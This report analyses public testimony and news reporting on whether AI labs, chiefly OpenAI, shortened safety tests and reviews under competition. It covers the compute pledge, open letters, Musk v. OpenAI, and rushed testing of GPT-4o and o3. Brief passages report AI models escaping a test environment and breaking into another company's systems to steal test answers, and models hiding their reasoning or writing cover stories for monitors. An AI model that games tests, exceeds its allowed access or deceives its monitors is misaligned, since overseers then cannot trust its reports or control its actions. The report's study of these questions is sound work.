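# Public testimony and reporting that AI labs knowingly cut safety corners under competition

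## What are AI labs accused of, and what would show it?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a new model, they usually run safety evaluations, which test whether the model can do something dangerous, or help a person do it, such as making a biological weapon. They also publish a model card (or system card), which describes the model's abilities, safety tests and known risks. Much of this practice began as company policy and voluntary promises.

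Since 2024, employees, former employees, court witnesses and journalists have accused AI labs of knowingly cutting safety work short to keep pace with rivals. The charge is that labs compressed tests, skipped internal reviews or delayed safety reports to ship products, and that their leaders understood what they were giving up. Jan Leike made a version of this charge when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, and others still make it. In September 2026, *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) reported researchers' view that the leading companies were racing while safety fell behind. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, industry insiders told Mills (2026) that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Two months later, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were accusing their managers of putting the race first, according to *AI safety concerns spark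 researcher-management rift over model risks*, The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of Axios reporting.

### Two accounts of how a catastrophe would happen

The accusation is relevant to a disagreement about how AI could go catastrophically wrong. One view is that catastrophe would come from labs that knowingly cut corners on safety because rivals would otherwise get ahead. Another is that it would come from labs that sincerely believe mistaken evidence that their models are safe.

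Amanda Askell and her co-authors argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition can push AI companies to spend less on safety. If one of several companies building similar systems speeds up by cutting spending on safety, security and impact evaluation, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to make the same cut. This can continue until winning is barely worth it even to the winner. Andrew Critch and David Krueger write in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that teams that know how hard it is to make their systems safe might still divert resources from safety to beat a competitor. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) extends the argument to states, whose officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI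 if the alternative were to lag behind a rival.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the idea that competition leads people to cut safety corners. People in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development, and the researchers compared the influence of the level of risk, the players' own willingness to take risks and their position in the race. The main result was that falling behind drove players towards unsafe development. A game like this can show that people respond to competitive pressure by taking risks, but only evidence from inside a particular company can settle whether it did so before a particular launch.

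The other account is that company leaders don't recognize some safety problems. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025) that some problems are "legible", meaning that leaders understand them and are unlikely to release a model while they remain unsolved. Other problems are obscure or commonly overlooked, and leaders will release a model despite them because they don't know there is a reason to wait.

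After reading Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist asked in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* whether a system card would look any different if a company had released a deceptive model while wrongly believing that it had checked enough. The blogger argued that if a lab runs the same tests on many snapshots of a model and keeps training until most of them pass, passing is only weak evidence. Anthropic researchers who co-wrote the assessment replied that this misdescribed their process. One added that the case for release rested on the model being too weak to cause a catastrophe, and that nobody had meant the alignment tests to prove it safe. Another said they carried on until they were reasonably confident that no remaining issue was "severe enough to be worth delaying the launch over", which makes the launch schedule part of the safety judgement.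 *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes a similar gap in published test reports. It criticises Google DeepMind for ruling out dangerous hacking abilities without stating what result would have changed its mind, and notes that companies sometimes test models without crucial tools, which makes the models look weaker than they are.

Dai's argument depends on leaders stopping for a danger they can see. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts they would. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, he predicts that a company unable to show that a very powerful system is safe would build it anyway, because a pause long enough to fix the problem would take years and leave the company unable to compete. He expects even responsible firms to behave much like the rest, since "competitiveness will drive most of their actions". He thinks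 companies probably would not pause if they believed they were imposing a 5 percent annual risk of existential catastrophe, though some might if they put the risk above 50 percent. He also thinks a company notably more careful than its rivals would often be right to continue, because it could use its position to reduce the risk the others create. If he is right, a lab that knowingly goes ahead is not necessarily acting in bad faith.

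The record of cut corners is the closest available test of this disagreement. Dai's assumption would look weaker if leaders have already dropped precautions whose purpose they understood. The race-centred account would lose its best evidence if they dropped nothing important, or did not realise what they had dropped. The two explanations also call for different remedies. Rules or agreements that bind every competitor would help against a race, but a lab that trusts a bad test would release the same dangerous model even if it had no rivals.

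In practice the two accounts overlap. Critch and Krueger list "unrecognized misalignment", meaning a system whose makers wrongly believe that its goals suit them, as a separate risk from races, but say that races make it more likely. Hurried testing, for example, could easily miss such misalignment. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues against building superhuman AI, finds "a grain of truth" in the explanation that race incentives drive the labs, but puts more weight on wishful thinking and habituation to risk. Its main example is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. Bridge engineers, by comparison, aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Continuing the work after giving such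 odds shows that he knows about the danger in general, but it doesn't show that he knew, on a given day, that his company was about to skip a test.

### Four claims inside the accusation

"Knowingly cut safety corners under competition" packs together four claims, each of which can be true or false on its own:

1. The omission claim: a lab dropped or shortened a safety step that it had promised or that was usual.
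2. The knowledge claim: the people who made the decision knew this.
3. The competition claim: they did it because of rivals.
4. The danger claim: the cut made a dangerous outcome more likely.

One of these claims can be true without the others, as a hypothetical case shows. A lab has promised to spend two weeks testing every finished model for help with biological weapons. An engineer mislabels a file, and the testers spend their two weeks on a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from partway through training. Executives see a report that lists the tests as complete and approve the release. The omission claim is true because nobody tested the model that the public received, but the knowledge and competition claims are false because no one decided to cut anything. If the executives had instead heard about the mix-up and released the model anyway to meet a date in an advertising contract,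 the case would look the same from outside the company. They would have acted knowingly, but it would still be unclear whether competition influenced them.

Evidence of hurry alone doesn't establish the competition claim, because even a monopolist has launch dates and revenue targets. Someone has to connect the schedule to another company's product. The danger claim is also hard to establish, because it concerns what would have happened otherwise. A compressed round of tests, like the one OpenAI insiders described for GPT-4o in 2024, may still reach the right answer about a model too weak to do great harm. Such a case can still show a habit of rushing tests, which would matter more with a stronger model.

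### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Sworn testimony is the best public evidence of what executives knew and why they acted, because witnesses who lie risk prosecution, the opposing side can cross-examine them, and lawyers can question them about internal emails they wrote. But lawyers ask about what matters to their lawsuit, which may have little to do with safety, and a witness may be repeating what a colleague said.

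Signed statements come next, including resignation posts, open letters and amicus briefs, which are court filings that offer information or arguments from people who are not parties to the case. Signers risk their reputations, and readers can check what job each signer held and whether it let them see how the decision was made. But nobody cross-examines the people who sign an open letter, and many signed statements are about priorities and culture in general. An honest, well-informed statement that a lab put products ahead of safety may still not identify any test that was skipped.

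Anonymous sources in the press often supply missing details, such as how many days a team had for its tests, because people who would lose their jobs by speaking openly will talk to a reporter. Readers have to trust the reporter's judgement of who these people are and what they were in a position to see. Several sources who agree are stronger evidence than one, unless they all heard the story from the same person.

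Late or missing documents are the weakest evidence about a lab's motive. Anyone can compare a model's release date with the date of its model card, so this is the best evidence that a report was late. But the dates don't show whether the lab ran the tests on time and wrote them up slowly, or who decided to wait. Campaigners have therefore had to word their accusations carefully. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI's complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuses Google of violating the "spirit" of its promise to assess risks before release. It uses the word "explicitly" only for Google's failure to say whether governments had taken part in the testing.

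### The promises

Judging the omission claim requires a standard, and most of it can be drawn from four documents. The oldest is OpenAI's 2018 Charter, in which the company expressed concern that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It defined AGI as autonomous systems better than humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". A breach would be hard to prove, because OpenAI left itself to judge which rivals qualified and deferred the details to case-by-case agreements. The Charter also doesn't cover how to test a model. But it shows that OpenAI understood how a race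 could crowd out safety work years before anyone accused it of letting that happen. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later cited the commitment to assist a rival as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. Euronews (2026) reported in April 2026 that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a rival.

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the US government. The White House's fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), records a promise of "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release". The fuller text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), adds that companies will publish reports on significant new models, including the safety evaluations they ran, but sets no deadline for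 the reports. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which in July 2023 meant more powerful than GPT-4 or Claude 2. A company could argue that a cheaper or equally powerful model was not covered. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out at the time that the announcement also omits any principles for deciding whether to release a model. A lab could therefore find a serious danger in testing and still release the model without breaking the commitments as written.

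OpenAI's own rules went further. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, graded models from "low" to "critical" on four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and the model's ability to act autonomously. A model scored "high" on weapons if, for example, it gave meaningfully improved help that would let someone who had taken an introductory university biology course create a biological threat. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. It would evaluate models "before, during, and after training", including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled.

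The framework assigned a Safety Advisory Group to review the evidence and recommend action. The company's leadership made the final decision, could act without the group, and answered to a board that could reverse its decisions. OpenAI also anticipated commercial and cultural pressure, and planned yearly safety drills that would consider how to withstand "the pressures of our business or our culture". It set no minimum length for the tests, so cutting them from several months to a week could break with custom and alarm the staff without violating the framework. OpenAI (2025) still described the "medium" rule as current in February 2025, and the company replaced the framework that April, so its conduct before then should be judged against the first version.

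The broadest promise is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. A February 2025 update added signatories. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to assess the risks of its most advanced models before deploying them, to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. If safeguards cannot keep a risk below that point, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

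No earlier joint promise had included a commitment to stop. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments only "as appropriate", and may withhold sensitive commercial information from the public. The signatories' approach "may evolve" as long as they publish the change and their reasons. A lab therefore breaks this part of the agreement if it quietly departs from rules still in force, but not if it weakens them publicly and explains why.

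## What have employees and former employees said?

### Jan Leike and the 20 percent pledge

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, the same month the company accepted the Seoul commitments. He and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, had led its Superalignment team, about 25 people looking for ways to control future AI systems far more intelligent than humans. Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* (2024) quotes Leike's posts on X from 17 May, in which he wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities" and that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

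Leike was an executive, so he could see how OpenAI's leaders set priorities, and he had experienced the shortage of computing power himself. But he didn't name any test that the company had skipped, and his posts never mention a competitor, so they don't show whether rivals led OpenAI to hurry its products. Much of his complaint was about the future. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes him as wanting "much more of our bandwidth" to go to preparing for the next generations of models, and worrying that OpenAI was not on course to be ready for them.

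His point about computing power is easier to check, because OpenAI publicly pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" when it announced the Superalignment team in July 2023. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that the team never received anything close to that share. Researchers at OpenAI could also ask for "flex" compute (extra chips for projects that came up between quarterly budgets), but senior managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's requests for comment.

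Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported the size of the shortfall in The New Yorker in April 2026. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team told them that it got between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. According to the article, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

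The terms of OpenAI's pledge were open to interpretation. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of it in the final year. On the last reading, OpenAI was still on schedule when it disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it. Murati's reported answer makes that reading hard to believe. If the account is accurate, a senior executive knew that OpenAI would not keep a public safety promise, which is good evidence that the company acted knowingly. But the pledge was about research, not testing any particular model, so it is hard to say which release, if any, became more dangerous as a result.

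There is less evidence that rivals were the reason. The team's researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Kahn's sources also described office politics. Sutskever had voted in November 2023 to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, but the company soon rehired Altman after a staff revolt. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Five sources said the team's access to compute got worse after that, although another said the team had been short of it from the start.

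Altman first agreed with Leike, saying "he's right we have a lot more to do". The next day he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a longer statement. In *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, Brockman cited the company's work to release GPT-4 safely and its adoption of the Preparedness Framework. The two men wrote that they did not yet know when future models would reach OpenAI's safety bar, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". They did not mention the 20 percent pledge or the shortage of computing power.

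### Exit agreements and the right to warn

Many people who left OpenAI before Leike had a financial reason to keep quiet. The company's exit papers included a non-disparagement agreement, which barred signers from criticising the company. According to Kahn, OpenAI could take back equity they had already earned if they broke the agreement or even acknowledged that it existed. Those who refused to sign would lose their equity too. After Vox reported the terms in May 2024, Altman said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never used it to take back anyone's equity and was rewriting the paperwork. The silence of earlier leavers is therefore poor evidence that they were content with the company's safety work.

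Agreements of this kind were the first target of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter dated 4 June. Of its 13 signatories, 11 worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two had Google DeepMind as their current or former employer. Six signed anonymously, four of whom were still at OpenAI. They made four requests of AI companies:

1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and do not punish such criticism by withholding earned equity or other benefits.
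2. Give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Let staff raise concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories argued that companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have few duties to share it and "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They added that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that concerned them broke no law. They reported no incident or skipped test and did not mention competition between companies. Their letter supports the view that outsiders could not rely on labs to disclose problems, but it does not show whether there were any. OpenAI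 had already partly addressed the first request by promising to change its exit papers.

Two signatories, speaking for themselves, made a sharper charge. Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 and left in April 2024, and William Saunders, another former employee, warned that the company was in a "reckless" race for AI dominance, according to a news report carried by Slashdot. Their warning blames competition, but the other signatories did not sign it. Kokotajlo had earlier told Vox that he quit because he had slowly stopped trusting OpenAI's leaders to handle AGI responsibly. He formed that judgement over many events, and an outsider cannot easily test it. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight other researchers who had left at about the same time, including the co-founder John Schulman, but a list of resignations doesn't show why each person left.

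Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, gave more detail to a US Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) said that OpenAI had pioneered parts of the testing for dangerous capabilities but had also "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He feared that the company would miss a dangerous ability in a future model, and pointed to o1, which OpenAI had announced a few days earlier and which could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. His fear fits both accounts of catastrophe, since a lab that hurries its tests may then trust the results.

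Saunders's most concrete allegation was that, for long periods, vulnerabilities would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get past OpenAI's access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. An engineer could see this firsthand, and the claim is specific enough for OpenAI to refute if it is false. But Saunders did not say which executives knew about the vulnerabilities, or that executives left them unfixed to keep up with a competitor. He described the cause only in general terms, saying that "the incentives to prioritize rapid development apply to the entire industry". He expected OpenAI to reply that it was improving, but doubted that it would be ready in time.

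### The former employees and *Musk v. OpenAI*

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Saunders were also among twelve former OpenAI employees who asked a court to accept an amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a competitor, xAI, had sued the year before, accusing it of betraying its nonprofit mission. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* that most of the twelve had worked on AI safety research or policy. At least four had also signed *A Right to Warn*, so the two documents come partly from the same witnesses.

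At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. OpenAI planned to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that is supposed to balance profit with a public purpose, and the nonprofit would become only a shareholder. In passages quoted in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, the twelve argued that the nonprofit could then no longer enforce the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI. They said shareholders would want the company to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety to do so".

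This passage ties competition to safety more directly than Leike's posts or *A Right to Warn*. But it is a prediction, qualified by "potentially", about owners who did not yet have control, and it contains no claim that OpenAI had already cut corners. The company went ahead with a restructuring in October 2025, after which the nonprofit held 26 percent of the business.

One of the twelve, the researcher Todor Markov, added a personal declaration calling Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about his part in the non-disparagement agreements. According to The Decoder, documents with Altman's signature surfaced after he denied knowing about them. Markov's direct evidence is about employment contracts, but he inferred from it that Altman was probably lying about other things too, including his commitment to the Charter, which Markov called a "smoke screen" for attracting idealistic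 recruits.

Markov worked for Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, but he told Goldman that a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. His OpenAI stake makes it less likely that he spoke for personal gain. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegations about Altman. It said that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere", that its mission would stay the same, and that its new structure would match that of Anthropic, where some of the twelve now worked.

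Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief. She was deciding whether to dismiss some of Musk's claims before trial, and she ruled that the brief's factual assertions did not help her with the legal questions involved. She did not rule on whether the assertions were true.

The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Musk, Brockman and Sutskever testified, and Musk's lawyers focused largely on Altman's honesty, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly meant to undermine a competitor of xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

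Rosie Campbell, another of the twelve, testified for Musk's side. She had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, she testified that OpenAI came to focus less on research and more on commercial products while she was there. She had also worried that the directors who joined the board after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced. At the end of 2024, the company told her it was dissolving her team. About half its members left OpenAI rather than take other jobs there, according to an account of the trial on the website Sarkari Forms. Campbell thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without work like the team's.

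She was a witness against OpenAI, but some of her other answers helped it. Under cross-examination she accepted that commercial AI products needed large amounts of computing power, of the kind OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft, though she said the mission did not necessarily need it. She said she had signed the 2023 staff letter calling for Altman's return because she expected OpenAI's employees to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and she thought Microsoft was even less likely to be devoted to safety. She also said that xAI's approach to safety was probably inferior to OpenAI's. These comparisons are close to Greenblatt's argument that a relatively careful lab may do more good by staying in the race than by leaving it.

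This part of Campbell's testimony concerned OpenAI's general direction, though the jury also heard about particular safety reviews. It is strong evidence that the company gave up long-term safety work, because she spoke under oath about a team she belonged to. It is weaker evidence that competition was the reason, since a company can shift towards products without responding to a rival.

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took two hours to find unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the claims. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Because the case was dismissed over timing, the outcome did not establish whether OpenAI had neglected safety. A ruling on the merits might not have done so either, because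 the main legal questions were whether Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves.

### Staff and executives in 2026

Two months after the verdict, a much larger group made competition central to its case in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published on 28 July. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed it when it first appeared, and Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 a few days later. This time the signatories included people who run the labs. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leike, who now works at Anthropic, also signed.

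The signatories warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said society might need more time, but "intense competitive pressure" discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, went further in a personal comment beside the letter, describing a "deadly race" in which "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

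The letter's signatories were not asking any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The letter followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. Altman said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI also supported the letter's aim in a company statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

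This is the most important public statement for the competition claim, because executives who help decide how fast their companies move acknowledged in writing that rivals make it hard to slow down. The letter is evidence of pressure, but none of the executives admitted in it to dropping a safety step for that reason. Blaming the race also suits them, because they can ask governments to fix it without defending any particular decision of their own.

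Four months later, staff were more critical of their managers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources. It reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, which had proved difficult or impossible to control in some tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees who understood what releasing the models would mean said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

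Given the number of sources, the worry is probably widespread, but they feared a choice the companies had yet to make. They also spoke of profits, which rivals threaten but which a company would want anyway. Two of the details Mills reports fit the flawed-evidence account better than the race-centred one. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were; if so, the leaders did not fully understand what they were risking. Sources also said that some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. A lab with such a model could run every test it had promised and still reach the wrong conclusion.

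An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". As an example, Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

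## Were safety tests and reviews shortened or skipped?

Most of the signed statements by staff don't name a specific test that a lab cut. But newspaper reports and witnesses in *Musk v. OpenAI* describe hurried tests or disputed reviews for four OpenAI models: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and o3.

### GPT-4o's single week of tests

GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework, which it had adopted five months earlier. In July, three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the new tests to meet it. According to the article, testers squeezed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. One source said, "We basically failed at the process,"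 and complained that nobody knew at that point whether the model was safe.

A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, gave the newspaper a more favourable account. He acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete the tests. He had foreseen the problem in April and raised it with the company's leaders, including Murati. They agreed that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In the weeks before the launch, the team held rehearsals and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results. He denied that the team had skimped on the tests, but said it concluded afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

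Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and had committed to allowing more time in future. OpenAI also says, in a statement on the website of the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, that more than 100 external red teamers, who probe a model for harmful behaviour, had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before its release. Those versions came from different stages of training, so this work could not replace tests of the finished model, but it does mean that the search for problems began long before the final week.

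The two sides largely agree on the facts. OpenAI compressed the tests, and its leaders knew weeks ahead that time would be short. Its own staff thought this departed from good practice, though it did not clearly violate the framework.

It is harder to establish what the leaders believed about the danger. Even the employees who were dismayed by the process expected GPT-4o to pass. Managers might have planned a party before the tests because they felt sure of the result, or because they had no intention of letting the tests delay them. The fallback plan favours the kinder interpretation, because it gave OpenAI a way to keep its date without releasing a model that had failed. But the plan could work only if one hurried week of testing was enough to reveal a problem. An executive could have sincerely trusted that week's tests and been wrong, which is how a catastrophe would happen under the flawed-evidence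 account.

The article's sources blamed the rush on a launch date, not on a rival. Saunders similarly said in a podcast interview that he had noticed "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. No one in the article said that the tests had missed a dangerous ability. The episode is good evidence of a habit of fitting tests around launches, but there is only weak evidence that this habit had yet put anyone at risk.

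### Days instead of months for o3

Nine months after Held promised more time, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing further. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary published on 11 April. They said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models, with fewer resources for reducing the risks. The newest of these models was o3, which OpenAI was about to release. Testers of GPT-4 had up to six months.

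*OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, Windows Central's account of the report, cites a person who had worked on GPT-4's tests as saying that some of the model's dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing. A round of tests lasting a few days would have ended well before then. Experience can make testing faster, since testers know to look for problems they found in earlier models and a computer can repeat old tests quickly. Abilities that nobody has thought to test for are harder to find quickly, and new models are the most likely to have them.

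The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the sources also criticised OpenAI for running some evaluations on checkpoints instead of the final model. A former technical employee called this bad practice, because further training after a test may add abilities or weaken safeguards without the testers seeing the change. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. If so, testing them instead made little difference, but outsiders could not compare the two versions before the release.

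Another complaint was about fine-tuning, which means giving a finished model extra training on specialised examples. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning versions of its models to see whether they could be misused, for instance to develop a biological weapon. Testing these versions gives a better idea than ordinary tests do of the most help a determined expert could get from a model. The work is expensive because it needs special datasets and outside specialists, and the Financial Times found that OpenAI had done it only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model released earlier in 2025, included a result showing that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but no such result for any newer model. Testers could therefore have underestimated what the newer models could do.

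Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI credited automated tests with much of the time saved, and said it had tested its models for catastrophic risks and reduced those risks. It also said that no agreed standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practices and was open about its methods.

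METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, published an account of its o3 testing when the model came out later that month. It said it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. It expected that more effort would have led to better performance, in which case the hasty testing made the model look less capable than it was. METR did some of the testing and spoke on the record, and its account matches that of the anonymous sources on the central point.

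The evidence that OpenAI shortened its tests is stronger for o3 than for GPT-4o. More sources reported it, an outside tester said something similar on the record, and OpenAI defended the faster schedule instead of denying it. The company had also heard complaints about GPT-4o's tests and promised to allow more time, so its leaders knew that staff considered one week too short. Heidecke may still have been sincere in his reply and believed that automation made up for the lost months.

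This is also the only one of the four episodes in which insiders reportedly named competition as the cause. According to The Decoder, they said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* gives the same explanation and adds a comment from Kokotajlo that the companies were all in a rush. But Windows Central quotes a person testing o3 who pointed to customers: "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". Testers know how many days they had, but may only be guessing why executives set that schedule. The sources' explanation is plausible, but it would be much stronger if an email or meeting minutes supported it.

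### Two reviews at issue in *Musk v. OpenAI*

GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo came up at the 2026 trial in connection with the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models internally at OpenAI before release. Campbell testified on 7 May that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing, its search engine, before the safety board had evaluated it. She did not think the model presented a huge risk, but *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports her concern that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". The article describes the launch in India as one of the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to fire Altman in November 2023. It includes no reply from OpenAI about the episode.

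Campbell gave good evidence that a release went ahead without a required review, but much less evidence about who knew. Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, deployed the model, and OpenAI's executives could have approved the launch, overlooked it or found out afterwards. Her answer about whether the release was dangerous helped OpenAI.

Murati described the other episode in a video deposition that the jury saw on 6 May. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the safety board. A lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, and she said "No". Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that she checked with Jason Kwon, a senior executive who had joined the company as its general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. As a precaution,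 she made sure that the board reviewed the model.

The next day Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, made the more damaging claim that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one, according to Piedmont Exedra. Molo was questioning David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert on nonprofits for Musk's side. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was giving an opinion on facts that Molo had asked him to assume, so his answer does not confirm them.

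Murati and Molo appear to contradict each other about whether the review took place. Peters describes the model in Murati's testimony only as one of OpenAI's GPT models, so the two may have been talking about different releases, or the review may have come after the launch. If they meant the same model and the same review, Murati is the better source because she was under oath and describing something she had done herself, while Molo was arguing his client's case. By her account, the safety board did review the model in the end, which leaves only an attempt to bypass it.

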